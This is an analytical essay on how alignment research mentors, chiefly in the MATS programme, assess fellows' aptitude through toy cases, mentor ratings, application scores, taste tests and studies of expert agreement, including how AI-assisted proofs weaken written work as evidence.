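The project on Löbian cooperation changes one assumption in existing mathematics. The project on past and future selves needed a new toy case. It probably led to *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post that one of Ngo's fellows wrote during the main programme. The post gives the example of Dean, who wants to work hard but stays up late because he doesn't believe he will work hard tomorrow even if he goes to bed early.

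In the formal version, an agent chooses from the same short list of options at every step, and each of its successive selves does whatever seems best given what it expects later selves to do. Suppose a dull routine is worth 1 a day, a better one is worth 2, a wasted day is worth 0, and each day counts 90% as much as the day before. Each self expects that if it leaves the dull routine, later selves will waste every day after that. Keeping to the dull routine is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10, while trying the better one is worth only 2. So every self sticks to the dull routine, even though they would all gain by switching together.

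The fellow also explained that the model covers what each self expects later selves to do, but not what those selves believe or why they would carry out a punishment that hurts them too. The fellow hoped to prove that a shared identity can replace this kind of calculation, but offered that only as a conjecture. The post contains an exact statement, a solved example and a list of gaps. It also acknowledges that Ngo "contributed significantly to the ideas", so a reader can't credit all of the work to the fellow.

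Another post from Ngo's stream, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, proposes two properties that a theory of internally inconsistent agents might have, and tentatively suggests existing fields that might help make them precise. This is roughly the third step in Wentworth's scheme. The post could lead to a better theory than the post about Dean, but it gives a mentor much less to check.

### Training and the mentor's choice

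Ngo lists no required qualifications on that page. He wants "very clear and curious thinking", which applicants might show through blog posts or creative projects. His only constraint on projects is that fellows aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. His MATS stream on coalitions, by contrast, favours strong mathematical backgrounds.

Quick progress on a toy case is hard to interpret because it may reflect training rather than aptitude. Garber and colleagues show that giving either player better information never lowers the best achievable payoff, which they describe as a direct corollary of a 2010 theorem in game theory. A fellow who had studied that theorem might get the result in an afternoon, while an equally able one who had not might need three weeks to prove it. The box of papers is a fairer exercise because it needs only school algebra, but someone who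 has taken a course in decision theory will still recognise it as a question about the value of information and know roughly what to expect.

The mentor's choice of case matters at least as much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the simplest model that would still give results they expected to hold more widely. Finding such a model is difficult, and a fellow who receives one on the first day skips that step. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that many problems in the mathematical theory of agents are either ill-defined or too hard, such as reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. To make progress, somebody has to formalise such problems in a way that makes them solvable and keeps some of their relevance to AI. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed.

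Tsvi Benson-Tilsen went further in the same discussion, doubting that anyone can usefully point people at the parts of alignment that matter. Benson-Tilsen complained that people don't seem inclined to sit with unresolved questions and keep looking "outside of the streetlight's glow for years", but acknowledged that this view might be deluded. Mentors design toy cases to be tractable, so if Benson-Tilsen is right, a fellow who solves one in a week has shown a useful skill but not the rarest one. A mentor might learn more by describing the larger problem and asking the fellow to find a case small enough to solve.

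### When an AI can do the proof

Until recently, solving a hard toy case was at least good evidence of mathematical ability. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), an early-career mathematician reports being sure by March 2026 that the leading AI models could prove new theorems worth publishing. By August, according to Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), these models had begun refuting long-standing conjectures and solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Such an AI can easily handle a box of papers, producing everything the fair fellow found, and most of what the strong one found, if somebody asks it the right questions. A written solution is therefore now weak evidence about the person who hands it in. The same problem affects written tests for applicants.

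People disagree about how much an AI user's own skill still matters. The mathematician who started the LessWrong discussion described amateurs successfully asking an AI to prove a career-defining theorem. A commenter replied that the big breakthroughs had so far come from strong professionals who asked AI to prove important results. If the commenter is right, a fellow's results with AI are still some evidence about the fellow, though they may mostly reflect what the fellow already knew.

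Collas argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematical work and that its product is human understanding. Alignment researchers have a further reason to care about understanding. *Agent foundations* describes a classical view of mathematics in which axioms and theorems needn't reflect anything in reality. An AI can prove that the robot should ask whenever e is below 0.4, and a computer can check the proof, but somebody still has to decide whether any real AI system resembles the robot.

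In October, the fellow who wrote about Dean took the idea further in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which shows one way to divide the work between a person and an AI model. The fellow used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 extensively to find and understand earlier research and to draft some of the mathematics, then reviewed and substantially rewrote the mathematics and wrote the prose alone. Readers have to take this account on trust, but the post also contains a judgment and a puzzle that the fellow presents as personal. The fellow finds one kind of stable outcome much more interesting than game theorists do, though they already know about it. The fellow also suspects that a more coherent player should have fewer stable outcomes, but admits struggling to find a definition of coherence that makes this true.

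AI can suggest cases as well as solve them. In the LessWrong discussion, a mathematician reported that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems during work on a survey paper on mathematics for AI safety, and the mathematician was releasing them as a public collection. So even a fellow's choice of case is weak evidence of aptitude unless they can explain it. A mentor can ask which other cases they considered, why they rejected those, and what they expect this one to show about the larger problem.

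Alignment mentors seem to have published little in 2026 about how to judge toy-case work done with AI. Ngo's page doesn't mention AI help, but its emphasis on understanding fits such work well. The simplest approach is probably to let fellows use any tools they like, then talk to them about the result without a screen.

In that conversation, the mentor could test the strong fellow's conclusion that the robot should ask whenever the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, they could ask what happens if losing the letters is worth −50 and the robot is again 60% sure that the papers are rubbish. Acting is now worth −14, so the alternative to asking is to do nothing. An owner who errs 30% of the time is still less likely to be wrong than the robot, but asking is worth 4.2 − 6 = −1.8, so the robot should leave the box alone. A fellow who understands the case will see that the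 conclusion depended on equal stakes, and may have said so before the mentor asked.

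## How far mentors' early ratings can be trusted

At the end of a fellowship, a mentor has to turn everything a fellow has done into a few ratings or a reference. In May 2026, MATS compared several cohorts' ratings with application scores, research plans and later publications. The analysis has no byline, but it is almost certainly MATS's own work, because its writer uses "I", worked from MATS's internal records with the names removed, and recommends changes to the next selection round.

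The analysis shows what happens when mentors score several qualities of the same person. Anyone rating fellows on the five behaviours would be doing the same, although the analysis doesn't cover those behaviours.

### Four ratings that move together

Mentors in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 scored each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to MATS's aims). MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* applies principal component analysis to these scores. This method finds the weighted combination of the four ratings on which fellows differ most, then the combination that best captures the remaining differences, and so on. Each combination accounts for a share of the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the four ratings were unrelated, the first combination would account for about 25% of the variance.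 If every mentor gave each fellow the same score on all four, it would account for 100%.

| Cohort | Fellows | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 62% | 21% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 60% | 23% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 66% | 22% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 69% | 21% |

The first combination weights the four ratings almost equally, so it is essentially an average, or an overall rating of the fellow. Shares of 60% to 69% imply that the average correlation between pairs of ratings was about 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

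The second combination matters more than the analyst acknowledged. The written summary gives its share of the variance as 10–15%, but the table on the same page gives 21–23%, nearly as much as a single rating contributes. So mentors were probably distinguishing fellows by something besides overall quality.

The coding test gives a hint of what that might be. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that cohort 8.0 fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (a correlation of −0.33 for each), but coding scores had little relation to ratings for domain skill (−0.12) or research execution (−0.08). If mentors had only one impression of each fellow, coding scores should be related to all four ratings about equally. But only 70 fellows had both a coding score and ratings, and the pattern had mostly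 disappeared in cohort 9.0.

### Halo effect or real connection

The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. A mentor who enjoys a fellow's clear explanations may also overrate their knowledge and execution. MATS concluded that the halo effect in its ratings is "real and consistent across cohorts".

The numbers can't establish that, because the four qualities may really go together. A fellow who knows the field well will probably get more research done, and one who cares about AI safety will probably read more about it. Either explanation would account for a large first combination.

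If two mentors rated the same fellows without discussing them, their ratings could help show whether the correlation between knowledge and execution comes from a halo effect or from qualities that really go together. A halo effect occurs within one mentor's judgment, so the first mentor's ratings of knowledge would correlate with their own ratings of execution but not with the second mentor's. If the qualities really go together, the first mentor's ratings of knowledge should predict the second mentor's ratings of execution almost as well as they predict the second mentor's ratings of knowledge.

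MATS may already have some data for comparing different mentors' ratings of the same fellow, since some fellows received more than one evaluation. But the analyst averaged those evaluations before looking for common factors, which removed the differences between mentors that the comparison needs.

If the qualities go together, four good ratings give a fair picture of a fellow who is good in four ways. If the halo effect explains the whole correlation, averaging four ratings that correlate at 0.5 reduces a mentor's errors only about as much as averaging 1.6 independent ratings would. A mentor who praises a fellow on four counts in a reference could then be giving little more than one opinion.

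### What an application reveals

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tries to predict each fellow's average rating from their application. It uses coding score, level of education and technical background, and for the two later cohorts it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

The result is the share of variance in the rating that the application explains, from 0% (no help in predicting the rating) to 100% (perfect prediction). A formula with more features always fits the data it was built on better, even if the features are pure noise. The last column applies a standard correction for this, counting technical background as one feature.

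| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 3% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 26% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 15% |

MATS's overview says that applications explain "at most ~25%" of the variance in fellows' ratings. Two of the three uncorrected figures exceed that limit, but the corrected figures come close to supporting it. Either way, most of the variation came from something the application didn't capture, such as the project, the match with the mentor, or the mentor's scoring habits.

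No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. The analyst thought research independence looked meaningful in the two cohorts where reviewers had scored it. Of everything MATS measured, this score probably comes closest to capturing whether applicants ask their own questions, but it records reviewers' impressions of applications, and the reviewers hadn't watched the applicants do research.

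Mentors rate only the people who were admitted, which can hide a real link between a selection test and later performance. Suppose a test explains 25% of the variance in later performance among all applicants, and a programme admits only the top 5% on that test. The people admitted have similar scores, so the test explains only about 4% of the variance among them (assuming both measures follow a bell curve). MATS accepted about 5% of its applicants in summer 2026. It used several criteria, so the effect on any one of them should be smaller, but the coding test's failure to predict mentors' ratings still doesn't show that coding ability is useless.

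### A month of watching people work

Mentors might judge candidates better by watching them work for a while than from an application. Most choose their fellows before seeing them do any research under supervision. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24 Neel Nanda instead accepted 30 people for a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, then kept 10 of them for the main programme.

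The summer 2026 data allow a small comparison between Nanda's judgment and the central screen, which scored each empirical applicant on rubrics marked by an AI model. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 23 of Nanda's trainees were also in the general pool. Nine passed the central screen and 14 failed it. Five of those who passed (56%) and eight of those who failed (57%) then made at least one stream's ranked list of people it wanted. Among all applicants who reached the last stage of the empirical track, 19% did.

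So people Nanda had chosen to train were in demand whether or not they had passed the central screen. But MATS notes that some of the rankings may have come from Nanda's own process, in which case the comparison partly shows that Nanda's judgments agreed with each other. The groups had only nine and 14 people, so their true rates could also differ a great deal.

Nobody has published what the 20 people who didn't continue in 2024 did afterwards. If several have since done excellent research, the month of training was a less accurate filter than it looks. If none has, they may have lacked either aptitude or the mentor and stipend that the other ten received.

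Beth Barnes, who was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. People start with different skills, but an employer mostly wants to know how fast they will improve. How well people did also seemed to depend on whether they worked in the office and how much energy Barnes had put into managing them. A fellow whose mentor is travelling for three weeks could look worse for the same reason.

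### Research plans as a second opinion

Fellows at MATS also write a research plan, which reviewers grade. A theory fellow produces little else early on that someone other than the mentor can assess, so the grades would be valuable if they were a reliable sign of aptitude.

MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these grades with mentors' ratings by rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree on the order of people. The correlations were 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. The correlations between plan grades and the number of later publications were 0.03, −0.04 and 0.04. These are so close to zero that they suggest no useful relation, though the analyst called the links with publications "modest but generally positive".

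The apparent decline from 0.23 to 0.06 may also be chance. With 72 fellows, a correlation of 0.23 is barely distinguishable from zero, and samples of this size can easily produce a drop this large. MATS also changed its grading rubric, and the newest version may measure something mentors don't consider, such as how much the project would reduce risks from AI.

The weak correlation between the mentor's rating and the plan grade doesn't show which is better, though MATS calls mentors' ratings the "cleaner instrument". The mentor has seen much more of the fellow's work, but the reviewer doesn't have to work with the fellow and has less reason to like them. Neither the rating nor the grade has a record of predicting good research.

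### Testing taste when AI can sit the test

For summer 2026, many of MATS's empirical streams asked applicants to take a test of research taste, by which MATS means good judgment about research direction. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical line of research about nanobots and received a score and a grade. The table shows the results for the 393 people who took the test, from MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*.

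| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as well on average as the best honest group. The simplest explanation is that an AI model can write an answer that seems to show excellent taste, just as it can solve a toy case. But some of the 24 may have been able to write a good answer without help, and MATS may have missed other applicants who used AI and earned the top grade.

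Among everyone who took the test, scores weakly predicted which applicants streams ranked. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The central application score did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so combining them ought to work better than using either alone.

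Being wanted by a stream isn't the same as having taste, though. Streams rarely ranked the flagged applicants despite their high scores, which suggests that streams could see the grades. Some of the test's success may therefore come from streams relying on it. When MATS wrote the analysis, the summer fellows had only just started, so there were no mentors' ratings or research to compare with the scores.

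### Early verdicts and later work

Mentors tend to rate their fellows highly. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors evaluated 56 of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 and rated the case for supporting their continued research at 8.1 out of 10 on average. In the four cohorts that MATS analysed in 2026, overall ratings averaged between 7.2 and 7.5. In one of these, cohort 8.0, half of the fellows scored between 6.6 and 7.75, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. When a mentor gives one fellow 7 and another 7.5, the difference may mean very little.

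Averages stayed in this range while MATS changed how it selected people and applicant numbers grew. The analyst concluded that the quality of applicants probably sets the limit. Another possibility is that mentors judge fellows against others they have recently met, so a stronger cohort raises the standard and leaves the average unchanged. The overall averages for cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 (7.20, 7.34 and 7.16) don't show the steady rise in technical ratings that Kidd reported, but they also include ratings for knowledge and commitment.

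The 2023–24 mentors also made more specific, checkable judgments. They thought that 77% of the fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found an AI safety research organisation. MATS's publication records cover 51 people whose last cohort was 2023–24 or its extension. Of these, 33 (65%) had published at least one paper of any kind, a much lower bar than a first-author paper at a top conference. The mentors may still have been right, because they said only that fellows "could" do these things, and the two groups don't match exactly.

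A cruder check is to compare fellows who continued into an extension with those who didn't. MATS's records list each person under their latest cohort, and cohorts whose numbers end in .1 appear to be the extensions. Across the fifth to eighth programmes, 134 of 179 people in the .1 cohorts (75%) had published, compared with 69 of 116 (59%) in the others. The .1 cohorts had the higher rate in all four programmes.

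MATS and its mentors may have recognised the promising fellows, but the extra months of funding and mentoring could explain the gap just as well. Some of the others may have left for jobs where they don't publish.

Comparing mentors' ratings with what the same fellows went on to do would help most. MATS has both sets of records for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, but its main findings don't include this comparison.

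*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) describes how an anonymous senior researcher compared their early impressions of people with what those people went on to do. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety at the time, guessed from memory how promising each had seemed, and then looked up what each had done since.

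The researcher's opinions rose by an average of only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but opinions of individuals changed a good deal. The standard deviation of the changes, a measure of their typical size, was 1.37 points, and most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people the researcher now rated highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher concluded that "it seems like I'm pretty bad at identifying great people from a single meeting".

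The researcher reconstructed the first impressions years later, already knowing how people had turned out, which probably made the impressions look more accurate than they were. A mentor has ten weeks of meetings instead of one, so the result may not apply to fellowships. But theory mentors are looking for the rare person who will do exceptional work, and on this evidence, first impressions were worst at identifying such people.

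### Whether another expert would agree

Two studies have measured how far alignment researchers agree about research itself. The first, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to judge 135 AI-written proposals for experiments. Four researchers scored each proposal independently from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could therefore compare one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that researcher's discussion.

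Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the first researcher reported strong confidence after discussion.

To build a benchmark for AI models, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimated that human experts would match these labels 77% of the time by drawing a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checking whether the same proposal scored higher. A more common measure, which compares only proposals scored by the same second researcher, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

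The 77% figure is therefore the rate for clear cases. Mentors need little help judging fellows who are obviously outstanding or obviously struggling. The hard decisions are about fellows in the middle, and experts barely agreed on proposals in the middle.

A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The published schedule supports this estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. More time would probably have prevented some disagreements, since 17% of those the team classified came from somebody misreading the proposal. But mentors could still disagree after a week of reading, because 23% of the classified disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views about how to weigh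 importance, tractability and novelty.

AI models can't yet supply the second opinion. The best model Baig and colleagues tested matched the labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance.

All of those proposals were for experiments, but the other study, by Cooper and colleagues, covers conceptual arguments, and its results are more encouraging. Four people rated 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores. They then met for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, each person's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their revised ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. People who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true could still agree on how strong the critique was.

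The standard was easier to meet than in *TASTE*, because the raters had talked to one another and the final average included their own scores. Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In one, two raters each found the other's interpretation of the text implausible. Ratings of a critique's strength were hardest to settle between about 0.2 and 0.8, where raters often struggled to find reasons for a small difference.

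Theory mentors can probably agree on whether a fellow's objection works if they take the time to discuss it. It is harder for them to agree on how promising the fellow is, because they have to combine many such judgments and guess how the person will develop.

### Rating five signals without repeating one impression

If mentors scored each of the five signals on a form, the scores would probably correlate, as MATS's did. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow can remember a dull question as a deep one, or a long silence as careful thought. Five high scores would then look like strong evidence even though the mentor had formed only one opinion.

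Mentors can reduce this by scoring incidents soon after they happen and writing down what the fellow did. A note like "Found a learner that meets the definition but guesses at long questions" leaves less room for a general impression than "good at counterexamples: 8". When scores are due, a mentor can also score every fellow on one signal before starting on the next, which makes it easier to compare how two people handled the same kind of task.

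Better still, different people could score different signals. A second mentor could read several fellows' written counterexamples or toy cases with the names removed, and a research manager could judge whether a fellow came back to an unresolved step. If the scores still correlated, one mentor's halo effect couldn't be the reason. But judges who discuss the fellows with each other will soon share a general impression that could bias all their scores.

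Separate scores would be worth the trouble only if they predicted different things. Some theorists are quick to find flaws in other people's definitions but slow to propose their own, and a project might need one skill more than the other. If the five scores turn out to measure one general ability, mentors could drop most of them and spend the time reading fellows' work.

Nobody appears to have published a follow-up study of theory fellows that could settle this. The MATS analysis covers the whole programme, where theory fellows are a small minority, and its work on taste tests and application scores concerns the empirical track. If theory skills are the hardest to recognise, as Wentworth thought, the MATS results may overstate how far mentors' early ratings can be trusted for theory.

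MATS could start a study of whether mentors' early ratings predict fellows' later work using records it already has, with the later work assessed by judges who don't know the ratings. Its mentors rated 370 fellows in the four cohorts, and if one in nine did theory, about 40 were theory fellows. With 40 people, the study would probably detect a correlation of about 0.43 or more. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, MATS would need about 85 theory fellows, or roughly seven cohorts with a dozen in each.
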